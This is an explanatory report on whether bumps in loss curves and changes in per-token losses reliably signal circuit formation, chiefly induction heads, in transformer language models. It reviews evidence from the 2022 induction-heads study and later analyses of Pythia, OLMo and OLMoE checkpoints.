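# Loss-curve bumps and per-token loss changes as signs of circuit formation in neural networks

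## Loss, checkpoints and circuits: what the question is

A loss curve plots how badly a neural network predicts its data against how much training it has had. For large language models the curve falls steeply at first, then more and more slowly, and for most of a run it is very smooth. Occasionally it stalls, drops suddenly or bends, and some of these events happen while a particular mechanism is forming inside the network. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described the best-known case, a small bump in the training loss of transformer language models as components called induction heads form. Every training run records its loss anyway, so if such events were reliable signs, researchers could use them to watch a network's internal mechanisms develop with very little extra effort. This report asks how reliable they are.

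### Loss

Most language models learn by next-token prediction. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens (the context), the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Each adjustment, made on a batch of text, is a training step.

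The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 nats and 0.01 costs 4.61. This is the per-token loss: one token, in one context, before any averaging. The number on a loss curve is the mean of many of these:

average loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it), summed over N tokens.

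*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. The largest has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random would give a loss of 12.4 nats per token. Near the end of the first phase of training, its loss averaged 0.88, the same as if it had given every correct token a probability of about 0.41. The developers then switched to a different mix of text, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the next 100 steps. They warn against comparing the two levels directly, because loss depends on the text as well as the model.

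### Checkpoints

The training loss at each step is measured on the text used in that step. Comparing a model with earlier versions of itself on the same text requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Olsson and colleagues ran each of their checkpoints on the same 10,000 passages of 512 tokens and recorded the loss on every token. A token loss trajectory is the loss on one of those tokens, in its fixed context, across checkpoints.

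Checkpoints also let researchers look inside the model at each stage of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that if removing a component from the final model makes a skill disappear, the skill needs that component at that checkpoint. This does not show that the skill arose because the component formed.

Checkpoints saved too far apart can miss the formation of a circuit. The *K2-Horizon* developers saved one about every 250 steps, mainly so that they could restart after a failure, and later deleted most of them. One step of the largest model used about 34 million tokens, so 250 steps is more than 8 billion. Induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models of Olsson and colleagues. If that timing carried over, even before the deletions there would have been no checkpoint from the period when induction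 heads were forming. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, had this problem with OLMo, an open model family whose first public checkpoint comes at 4 billion tokens, and used Pythia instead. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Pythia's developers released it for this kind of study, with 154 checkpoints per model size, starting from random weights.

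### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which hold a vector of numbers for each token position. Each layer adds to those vectors, and after the last layer the model turns the vector at the current position into its prediction. Attention heads within each layer carry information from one position to another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a head performs two separable operations. The first determines where the head attends. The head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one, and positions whose keys match the query well get most of the attention. The second operation determines what the head copies from those positions and how that changes the prediction.

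A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The induction circuit is a pair of heads that continues a pattern already present in the context, [A][B] … [A] → [B]. For example, if a text mentions "Anna Berg", with each name a single token, and "Anna" appears again some sentences later, the circuit predicts "Berg" as the next token.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head works at every position and writes there which token came just before. At the position of "Berg" it writes, in effect, "preceded by Anna".
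2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "Anna". Its keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote, so the best match is the position that "Anna" preceded, namely "Berg".
3. The induction head copies "Berg" from that position and raises its probability as the next token.

The keys have in effect moved one place along, so a search for "Anna" finds the token after it. The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works for names that never occurred in the training data, and even for random strings.

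An ordinary one-layer model cannot build this circuit. A head in the first layer computes its attention from the current token, the token it might attend to, and their positions. The vector at "Berg" contains no information that "Anna" came before it, because no earlier head has added it. One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. If the model learned in training that "Berg" is plausible after "Anna", a head can attend to "Berg" anywhere in the context and raise its probability. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one such model were mostly copying like this. This kind of copying fails for an unfamiliar pair of names, because the model has not learned that one plausibly follows the other.

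Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their proof, Alice holds k bits and Bob holds the position of the one bit he needs. Alice can send Bob only one message, and because she doesn't know which bit he needs, it must be at least k bits long. Their inputs are combined into one sequence, where a marker precedes each of Alice's bits and only the marker before Bob's bit matches the last token. Any model that solves the induction task will then output Bob's bit. In a one-layer model, each head outputs a weighted average over positions, so Alice can compute her share of every average and send it to Bob, who finishes the calculation. The length of her message is about the number of heads times the vector size times the bits of precision, so this product must grow at least in proportion to the length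 of the input. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector size are enough, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of the length. The theorem is about solving the task on every possible input, so a small one-layer model may still get many natural cases right.

### Two scores

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour in order to find them in large models. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token earlier in the sequence, and raises that token's probability of coming next. Because the tokens are random, ordinary word statistics can't help predict them.

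The prefix-matching score measures the first half of that definition. In the form that Aoyama and colleagues give, the test sequence is n random tokens followed by the same n tokens again, usually with n = 50. The score of a head is

(1/n) · Σ α(i, i − n + 1), with i running from n + 1 to 2n,

where α(i, j) is the share of attention that the head at position i pays to position j. Position i − n is the earlier copy of the current token, so i − n + 1 is the token that followed it. A head that always attends there scores 1. The score covers where a head attends and leaves out what it then does. One head that Olsson and colleagues examined in a 13-billion-parameter model, which helps with translation, scored 0.85 on prefix matching and only 0.20 on their separate test for copying.

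The in-context learning score is the average loss at the 500th token of a context minus the average loss at the 50th. If the loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra context. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. A model that improves equally at both positions keeps the same score. The score measures the model's behaviour, not individual heads, so any mechanism that helps late in the context will change it.

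### Plateau, drop, bump and spike

A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls, and a drop is a fall that is fast compared with the training before and after it. The two often occur together in small models trained on artificial tasks. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list (modulo 17). The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150, then fell sharply. The share of attention going to the right positions had already risen noticeably during the plateau, so the mechanism began to form before the drop.

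A bump is subtler. A normal loss curve is convex, so it flattens as it falls. During a bump, it briefly gets steeper again. Despite the name, the loss need not rise, and on a plot the bump can look like a slight shoulder in a curve that falls throughout.

In a spike, the loss rises temporarily, usually because optimization is unstable. The *K2-Horizon* developers count a spike when the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. In the first phase of their largest run, half of the spikes lasted four steps or fewer. One small, harmless spike took the loss from 0.89 to 1.07 nats for a single step. At another point in the run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the developers had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

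### A worked example

Suppose an induction circuit forms between two checkpoints, and we compare the model's predictions on 100 tokens of text. Five of the tokens are repeated names like the second "Berg", and the model's probability for each rises from 0.02 to 0.60. Two others break the earlier pattern, because "Anna" comes up again but is followed by "said". The circuit pushes the prediction towards "Berg", so the probability of "said" falls from 0.10 to 0.04. The probabilities of the other 93 tokens stay the same.

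| Tokens | Probability of the correct token | Per-token loss (nats) | Change per token | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 repeated names | 0.02 → 0.60 | 3.91 → 0.51 | −3.40 | −0.170 |
| 2 broken patterns | 0.10 → 0.04 | 2.30 → 3.22 | +0.92 | +0.018 |
| 93 others | unchanged | unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | | | | −0.152 |

The average loss falls by only 0.15 nats, even though the circuit makes the five names thirty times as probable and two other tokens less probable. These changes are almost invisible in the average, which would fall by the same amount if the probability of each of the 100 tokens rose by about 16 per cent.

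### Three tests for a sign

To judge whether a feature of the loss is a good sign of circuit formation, researchers need to know, independently of the loss, when the circuit formed. Aoyama and colleagues, for example, fit straight segments to the rising prefix-matching score and take the first bend as the moment when induction heads emerge. A proposed sign can then be tested against that moment in three ways.

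A sign is sensitive if it appears when the circuit forms. The average loss is weak here because many circuits matter to very few tokens. If the seven tokens in the example were seven in 10,000, the average would fall by 0.0015 nats. A typical fluctuation in the K2-Horizon run was roughly 0.012 nats, eight times as much, based on the harmless spike that stood about 15 such fluctuations above its baseline. Timing can also hide a change. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden improvements are common throughout training, and that when enough of them happen at different times, their sum is a smooth curve. A hidden transition is a rapid change in a mechanism or a behaviour that leaves no visible mark on the average loss.

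A sign is specific if it is absent when no circuit is forming. Spikes meet this criterion very poorly. The final K2-Horizon model had 154 of them during training, and its developers suspect a learning rate that they kept high throughout. The jump from 0.88 to 1.10 coincided with a change of text. Bumps and drops are better candidates, but they also need to be checked against whatever else was changing in the run at the same time.

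Identity means that the sign points to one particular circuit. A fall of 0.15 nats in the average loss could come from an induction circuit or from a hundred small improvements, and the average alone doesn't show which. Per-token losses are much more specific, because "better on repeated names, worse on broken patterns" is close to a description of what induction does. But they measure behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, of induction heads that work without a previous-token head. In this design, the earlier head finds the previous "Anna" and passes on its position, and the later head attends to the token after it. Either design would lower the loss on the second "Berg".

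## The loss bump at which induction heads form

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, first noticed the bump in the loss curve of a two-layer transformer. Olah then looked for the tokens whose losses changed most during the bump. That search led to in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues, including Olah, followed this up in 34 transformers, each trained once.

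Twelve of the 34 models are small, with one to six layers. Six of these have only attention layers, and the other six also have MLP layers, which process each position separately and are standard in language models. All twelve trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 50 steps. Another six "full-scale" models range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters and have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each. The remaining 16 models either repeat the small designs but are trained only on books, or are part of an experiment with altered attention keys, discussed in a later section.

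### What changed together

Early in training, several measurements changed within the same short window. One was the gain from context, measured as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. This difference was less than 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats after it, and it stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the correct token at position 500 was about 1.5 times as probable as the one at position 50 (comparing geometric means), up from at most 1.16 times before the window.

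Olsson and colleagues define this score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, but they reverse the subtraction when they report the result. The same change can therefore appear as a fall from −0.15 to −0.4 or as a rise from 0.15 to 0.4. The change also appears across the whole context. Before the window, the loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a context, whereas after the window it kept falling well beyond that point.

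Induction heads appeared in the same window. The researchers found them with the prefix-matching score, using 25 random tokens repeated four times. The score doesn't use the loss, and in the small attention-only models it agreed well with a second measure computed directly from the weights. In full-scale models with more than 16 layers, the score also picks out a few heads that aren't induction heads, because they attend to the right token but then lower its probability.

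The loss curve also became steeper for a while. Olsson and colleagues describe this as the only point in training where the curve is not convex, but that is not strictly true, because they also report an unexplained loss spike in their six-layer model with MLPs. They found the bump in models of every size that had more than one layer.

One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, had no bump, no induction heads and little gain from context. The loss curves of the deeper small models first separated from the one-layer curve at the bump, so the extra layers had made little difference to the average loss before then.

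It is surprising that a single kind of circuit visibly changes the average loss. Learning arithmetic, for example, would change it far too little to see. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Neel Nanda, one of the paper's co-authors, said induction is so valuable because it lets the model predict repeated text with confidence, which is usually hard to do for ordinary text. If a 30-token passage recurs and the model recognizes the repetition after five tokens, it can predict the other 25 almost perfectly. Nanda also suspects that most circuits form abruptly and that this one was big enough for people to notice, though he calls that a toy hypothesis.

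Even this bump is slight. According to *transformer circuits*, an early online commentary on the team's videos, Olsson pointed out that it is easy to miss until you break the loss down by token.

The researchers chose the window from the slope of the in-context learning score, so that score was bound to change inside it. The induction heads and the loss bump did not have to appear in the same window, so it is a real finding that they did in the small models, which have a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens.

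### Ten thousand losses at once

To see more than the average, Olsson and colleagues picked one random token from each of 10,000 passages and recorded its loss at every checkpoint of every model. Each checkpoint then becomes a list of 10,000 numbers, which is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. A training run is a path through that space. They drew these paths in two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points is most spread out:

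1. Put the lists from all checkpoints of all the models in a series into one table. For the twelve small models, this has 2,400 rows and 10,000 columns.
2. Subtract the mean of each column, so that only the differences between checkpoints remain.
3. Find the 10,000 weights (with squares adding up to 1) that make the weighted sum of the losses vary most from row to row. These weights are the first principal component. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, in a direction perpendicular to the first.
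4. Plot each checkpoint using its two weighted sums as coordinates, and join up the checkpoints of each model in order.

The average loss is also a weighted sum, with the same weight on every token. Because PCA takes its weights from the data, it can pick up changes that cancel out in the average or barely affect it. The induction circuit in the earlier worked example and a uniform rise in every token's probability can lower the average equally but would move a checkpoint in very different directions in the larger space.

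On the plot, the path of every model with more than one layer turned abruptly in the same window as the other changes, but the one-layer model's path did not.

Nobody has established what the two axes mean. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan guessed that the first component was roughly the overall loss, since every model moves along it in one direction throughout training. He wondered whether the second was the gain from context, but dropped the idea because the models already move along that axis before induction heads appear. Nanda didn't know either, but he expected the two components together to span some meaningful directions, though neither would be meaningful by itself.

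A turn on such a plot can also appear when nothing in particular has happened. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, a path in which every step is pure chance. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, component k accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is about 61 per cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second. After t of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to

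cos(πkt/n).

The walk therefore moves in one direction throughout along the first component, while along the second it goes out, turns halfway through and comes back. Plotting the two components against each other gives a smooth arc, which looks like steady progress with a change of course in the middle. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied paths of weights, but the same mathematics holds for paths of losses.

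A bend by itself is therefore weak evidence. The bend Olsson and colleagues found is harder to dismiss because it is more abrupt than the gentle curve of a random walk, and because the curves for one-layer models, plotted on the same axes, don't have it.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar analysis to the outputs of small transformers trained on regression problems. The researchers could write down two ideal solutions to these problems, one general and one specialized to the training tasks, and mark both on the plot. In some runs, the model's path bent towards the general solution on its way to the specialized one. The plots of language models had no such reference points, so they show when behaviour changed direction but not what it changed to.

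### Which tokens changed

To find out what had changed, Olsson and colleagues compared the log-likelihood of each token in the opening of the first Harry Potter novel at the start and end of the window. Most of the changes were on tokens that occur more than once. The later checkpoint was better at predicting repeated sequences, but worse when a repeated token was followed by something new.

The losses on two tokens were tracked throughout training, and they moved in opposite directions during the window in which induction heads form. The loss on "leys", the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", fell sharply. That phrase appears several times in the passage. The loss on "Potter" rose where "Mrs Potter" first appears, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", because the model now gave more probability to "D", the first token of "Dursley".

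The rise in loss on "Potter" is more informative than the fall on "leys". The loss on "leys" could fall for many reasons, such as the model learning to spell an unusual name. A simultaneous rise on "Potter" is harder to explain unless the model has begun to copy from earlier in the text.

One paragraph of a novel is still an anecdote, and the researchers present it as one. Their systematic version uses the 10,000 tokens again. They subtract the list of losses at the start of the window from the list at the end, then scale the result to length 1:

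v = (L_end − L_start) / ‖L_end − L_start‖

The vector v is the direction in which the model's predictions moved during the window. Removing an induction head from a small model tends to move the losses in the opposite direction, as a later section explains. But v also includes everything besides induction that a small model learns from the roughly 2 billion tokens it trains on between the two checkpoints.

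### Small and large models

Olsson and colleagues plotted how fast the loss falls with the logarithm of the number of training tokens, for models of several sizes. Smaller models improve faster on one side of the window in which induction heads form, and larger models improve faster on the other.

The paper is inconsistent about whether small models improve faster or slower than large ones before the change. It first states that they improve more slowly, then calls it unsurprising that they learn more quickly early on. Filan, describing the plot on AXRP, took it to show small models improving faster before the change and large models improving faster after it. He also described how the slope flattens, steepens suddenly as the heads form, and then flattens again, which is how a bump in the loss curve appears in its slope. Nanda said the reversal between small and large models was still a mystery.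 Without an explanation of why induction heads would cause the reversal, it adds little to the case that they do.

The in-context learning score is also puzzling because, after the window, it is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, and it hardly changes with further training. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Nanda estimated the 13-billion-parameter model's advantage over the 13-million-parameter one at about 1 nat by the 10th token, 1.2 nats by the 100th, and slightly less by the 8,000th.

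The score is therefore a poor guide to anything that forms later. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, and matching that improvement at the 500th token probably gets harder as the easy gains run out. Olsson and colleagues accept that new mechanisms may be needed just to keep the score constant. They also acknowledge that their case that induction heads account for most in-context learning is stronger for the window than for the end of training.

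### Other explanations for the coincidence

The sharp changes in induction heads and in the gain from context are very unlikely to coincide by accident in so many models, and the simplest explanation is that the heads produce the gain. More than 75 per cent of the final gain appears in the window when the heads form, although Olsson and colleagues warn against crediting all of it to them.

The 34 models are not independent tests, because all models trained on a given dataset were given the same tokens in the same order. If a stretch of unusually repetitive text came up after 2 billion tokens, it might bend all their loss curves at once. To check this, the researchers trained some of the small models on a dataset of books alone, and the change developed in the same way. The one-layer models are also evidence against this, because they were trained on the same text and showed no bump. The order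 of the data is therefore an unlikely explanation for small models, but the researchers did not repeat the check at full scale.

Changes to the training schedule are a more awkward problem. Olsson and colleagues write that the window doesn't appear to match any scheduled change, but whether that is right depends on which window they mean. Their main text puts it at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Their description of the small models puts it at 1 to 3 billion. (The web version of the paper has lost the dash and reads "13 billion", which is impossible for models that trained on about 10 billion.) With the second range, the small models' schedule looks like this:

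| Tokens read by a small model | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 billion | Warm-up: the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rises to its full value |
| 1 to 3 billion | The bump, induction heads and the jump in gain from context |
| About 5 billion (step 4,750) | Reduction in weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero |
| About 10 billion | End of training |

The end of warm-up overlaps the beginning of the window. Warm-up can't be the whole cause of the bump, because the one-layer models went through warm-up without one, but it might affect the timing. It doesn't completely determine the timing, since two-layer models with altered keys went through the change earlier on the same schedule. If the window were 2.5 to 5 billion tokens instead, warm-up would end before the window began, but the weight-decay change would fall right at the window's end.

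That weight-decay change produced a false sign of circuit formation, a slight deviation in the small models' loss curves at exactly the same step in each. It also put a kink in the weight-based measure of induction heads, so schedule changes can also affect direct measurements of the circuit. The cause is easy to find with several curves and a record of the settings, but someone who had only one curve and no record could easily mistake the deviation for the start of a new mechanism.

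For the full-scale models, the main weakness is the spacing of the checkpoints, each of which comes at twice the step number of the one before. Step 2,048 corresponds to 2.15 billion tokens, and step 4,096 to about 4.3 billion, or possibly more in the two largest models. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion therefore contains about one checkpoint, and the checkpoints show only that the heads and the gain from context appeared in the same wide gap. Olsson and colleagues list this among their reasons for caution. Aoyama and colleagues later studied exactly when induction heads emerge in pretraining.

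Better timing would not rule out a shared cause. Induction requires a head in a later layer to use the output of a head in an earlier one. During the window, a model may acquire a general ability to combine layers in this way, which makes induction heads and several other mechanisms possible. The bump would then be a sign of combined heads in general. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative, especially for large models, which have many more heads available for other combinations. Above some size, those other mechanisms could account for more of the change than induction heads do.

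Comparison with the one-layer models cannot distinguish induction from other mechanisms that combine attention layers, because one-layer models can form none of them. The Harry Potter comparison favours induction, since most of the changes it picked up involve repeated text, but other mechanisms may also work on repeated text. Telling them apart takes experiments. The same paper includes some for small models, in which the researchers removed individual heads or altered the keys so that a single layer could perform induction.

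## Circuit timing in openly released training runs

The 2022 study linked the formation of induction heads to a bump in the loss. Since then, several researchers have looked for induction heads forming in models with public checkpoints or in small models of their own. They usually found that the heads form early and quickly. But most of these studies measure attention and don't examine the shape of the loss curve, so they are better evidence of when the circuit forms than of whether the bump is a good sign of it.

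### A formula for the timing

Aoyama and colleagues tried to predict, before training starts, when a circuit would form. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text each, varying the batch size B (the number of passages a model reads in one training step) and the context size C (the length of each passage in tokens). Each step therefore uses B × C tokens. They also included six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

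Researchers fitted three connected straight lines to the best head's prefix-matching score, one each for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau, and dated the emergence of induction heads to the first bend.

A regression on the logarithms of 35 such dates gave the number of steps, U, before the heads emerge:

U = e^13.26 · B^−0.37 · C^−0.62

Multiplying by the B × C tokens in each step gives the number of tokens:

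N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Pythia models have B = 1,024 and C = 2,048. The three factors are then about 574,000, 78.8 and 18.1, and their product is 820 million tokens, or roughly step 390. Doubling the batch size would make the heads form 23 per cent earlier in steps but 55 per cent later in tokens. Whether a circuit forms "earlier" in one run than in another can therefore depend on whether training is measured in steps or tokens.

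The predicted and observed token counts correlate at r = 0.986, partly because both contain the number of tokens per step as a factor. That number ranges from about 500 to 2 million in these models, so the counts would correlate strongly even if the formula predicted steps poorly. In a harder test, predicting steps for models left out of the fit, the formula still explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variation in most cases.

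Model size had no detectable effect on when the heads formed (p = 0.966). The confidence interval does not rule out a moderate effect, in which a model a hundred times larger would form its heads earlier or later by a factor of up to about 1.8.

The formula predicts emergence too early for the models of Olsson and colleagues. Those models read about a million tokens per step, in contexts of at least 512 tokens. For any split of those tokens between batch size and context length, the formula predicts emergence before 0.8 billion tokens, while the 2022 paper reports a window of 1 to 3 billion or 2.5 to 5 billion. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since that window marks the jump in gain from context and the formula predicts the first bend in a head's attention. The formula also has no terms for the learning rate, warm-up or vocabulary, and Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary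 size to matter.

If batch size and context length largely set the timing and model size doesn't, models of different sizes trained with the same settings should change at about the same step. This weakens one of the more striking parts of the 2022 evidence, the agreement between models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, because they were all trained on roughly the same number of tokens per step. Anything else that depends on the step count, such as the training schedule or a different circuit, could also line up across sizes. A more convincing test would change the batch size and check whether the bump still occurs when the heads form. Aoyama and colleagues changed when the heads form in this way, but they tracked attention and recall, not the bump.

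### Repeated pairs in the text

An induction head is only useful if pairs of tokens recur, so Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of passages that contain a repeated pair, keeping the batch and context fixed. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and end higher, but had no significant effect on when the rise began. When only 30 per cent of passages had a repeated pair, the heads did not form.

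They then trained 60 models on artificial text to separate two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat the first half of an earlier pair, like the second "Anna" after "Anna Berg". Reliability is how often the second half follows again. The heads formed only above a boundary that is roughly

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^−0.378.

The second half of a pair has to follow the first about 37 per cent of the time if one token in ten repeats the first half of a pair, and about 89 per cent of the time if only one in a hundred does. Reliability matters more than frequency because a copying head makes predictions worse whenever the pattern breaks. In the worked example at the start of this report, the pattern held five times out of seven, or about 71 per cent of the time.

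The training text therefore affects how visible the circuit's formation is in the loss curve. The heads form fast on repetitive text, which should concentrate their effect on the loss in a short stretch of training. If the text were less repetitive, they would form more slowly and affect fewer tokens, so any bump would be fainter.

Early formation isn't a sign of a good run either. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, the heads formed at earlier steps as the batch size rose from B = 4 to B = 512. The final loss improved only up to B = 64 and then got worse, probably because all these models trained on the same billion tokens, so larger batches left fewer training steps.

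### Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu compared three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its 7 billion parameters on each token. Xu tested about ten checkpoints of each model (eight for OLMoE) on sequences in which a random pair of tokens, AB, appears among filler tokens and A appears again later. Xu counted an attention head as an induction head if it attended to B at least 50 times as much as to a typical other position.

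Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that put much of their attention on the first token of the context regardless of the text. The table lists the checkpoint at which each milestone first appears, in billions of training tokens.

| Model | First checkpoint examined | At least three induction heads | At least half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.002 | about 6 | 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 23 | 264 |
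| OLMoE | 20 | 20 | 419 |

The induction heads appear within about the first 2 per cent of training in all three models. That percentage is not very informative by itself, because Pythia trained on 300 billion tokens and OLMoE on more than 5 trillion. The token counts at which the heads were detected are also only upper limits on when they formed. For Pythia, the main comparison has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and in a separate check Xu found a head far above the threshold at 2.1 billion.

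*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) narrows this down with 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M. In both models, the best previous-token head directed 37 per cent of its attention to the preceding token at step 512 (about 1.1 billion tokens) and 95 per cent at step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion). Induction followed between 1 and 4 billion tokens. This is reasonably close to the formula's 0.82 billion, which marks only the beginning of the rise. The two models' identical scores at step 512 are what one would expect if batch size and context length set the timing.

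The public checkpoints of OLMo and OLMoE probably start too late to show whether a loss bump accompanies the formation of induction heads. One of OLMo's three final induction heads already passes the threshold at the first checkpoint, after 2 billion tokens, and OLMoE's first checkpoint comes after ten times as many. In addition, Xu tracked attention rather than loss.

The attention sinks came much later. In OLMo and OLMoE, which the paper describes as trained on a public collection of web text called DCLM, half of the heads had become sinks only after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as the induction heads needed. In OLMo, the share of sinks went from 7 per cent of heads at 117 billion tokens to 70 per cent at 264 billion. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but those two checkpoints are 70,000 training steps apart, so the change could have been fairly gradual. The loss curve in that interval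 would still be worth examining, because well over half of the heads changed what they attend to.

A related change came later still in OLMo 2, a newer model in the same family. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted the heads that attend to a passphrase hidden in a long text when the model has to repeat it. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449. In the finished model, switching off the 87 heads that passed the test cut accuracy at recalling the passphrase from 100 per cent to zero, while switching off 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect.

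The number 87 is also a reason for caution about the jump, because it is far below the plateau of 300 to 449. Bayram notes that the count depends on the length of the test text and on the threshold. A head passes if its strongest attention lands on the passphrase in more than a tenth of the tests, so many heads gradually crossing that threshold could look like an abrupt transition. The evidence also comes from a single training run and includes no comparison with the loss.

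### The heads change while the skill remains

Xu found that many induction heads do not last through training, although the model keeps the skill. The natural reading in 2022 was that the heads form and then stay. Of all the heads that passed the induction test at first or at the end of training, only about a third passed both times. In OLMo, this was because new heads joined the original one. In Pythia and OLMoE, some strong early heads also stopped doing induction. OLMoE's two strongest heads at the first checkpoint attended to the right token about 160 times as much as to others, but by the end of training this had fallen to three times or less.

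Xu tested whether these heads still mattered by switching them off and measuring accuracy on the artificial induction task. In Pythia, switching off the heads that would later drop out lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at the time they formed. By the end of training, they had become attention sinks, and switching them off had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

The two OLMoE heads, by contrast, stopped attending to the token after the earlier A and attended to the earlier A itself. Removing one of them still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, even though it now failed the induction test completely. A possible explanation is that OLMoE partly relies on the alternative design seen in GPT-2, which begins with a head that finds the earlier copy. Final accuracy on the task was only about 4 to 5 per cent, so these effects are measured against a low baseline, and each model's results come from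 a single training run.

This kind of turnover barely shows in a loss curve. If one head takes over from another without a gap, the model predicts repeated text just as well as before, and neither the average loss nor the per-token losses need change. At best, researchers can use the bump to date when the model learned the skill, but they can't use it to identify which heads to look for in the finished model.

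### A skill that gets worse while the loss improves

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked how Pythia models complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." during training. The next word should be "Mary", the name that appears once. The 160M model started near chance and ended near perfect accuracy, but it got worse in between, preferring the correct name in only 31.7 per cent of prompts at step 2,000. Its average loss on a fixed sample of text nevertheless fell at every checkpoint, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

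The dip appeared in all nine other 160M runs that Dahiya and Blondin checked, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights. It also appeared with different names and sentence templates.

The researchers attribute this to two mechanisms that develop at different times. In one, some attention heads copy the repeated name into the prediction. To test this, they replaced the output of selected heads with those heads' average output on prompts that had no repeated name. This shifted the preference towards the correct name in all four models they tested. They also changed which name these heads read at the first "John", without changing the rest of the prompt. Their contribution shifted towards the new name, so the heads were copying a name rather than simply favouring "John".

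In the mature model, another head counteracts this by attending to the second "John" and lowering the probability of that name. It gave that position less than 1 per cent of its attention at step 2,000, 85 per cent at step 3,000 and 93 per cent by the end of training.

The researchers then replaced this head's weights in the model from step 2,000 with those from the final model, changing nothing else. Accuracy rose from 31.7 to 68.7 per cent. The transplant closed 35 per cent of the gap to the final model, measured by the log of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. The same operation closed 68 per cent in Pythia 410M and 41 per cent in Pythia 1B. The missing suppression is therefore a large part of the problem but not all of it, and the experiment doesn't explain why copying develops first.

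This is a very clear case of a hidden transition. A head that matters a great deal for one task went from almost inactive to strongly active within a thousand steps, while the average loss kept falling. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a very short bump could have been missed, but prompts for this task are so rare in ordinary text that there is little reason to expect one.

Even the loss on the correct name might not reveal the dip. At step 2,000, the model gave the correct name an average probability of 0.012 and the repeated name 0.024. An untrained model that guessed evenly among roughly 50,000 tokens would give each name 0.00002, so the loss on the correct name had fallen a long way since the start of training. The dip shows up only if one compares the two names directly, because the repeated name had gained even more probability.

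A dip like the one in Pythia does not guarantee a later recovery. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model on 100 million words and tested it on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. In 24 of 67 categories, the model came to prefer the ungrammatical sentences early in training and still preferred them at the end. Not all of these are failures of grammar, because some of the pairs are poorly matched, with different verbs in the two sentences.

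### The gap between two loss curves

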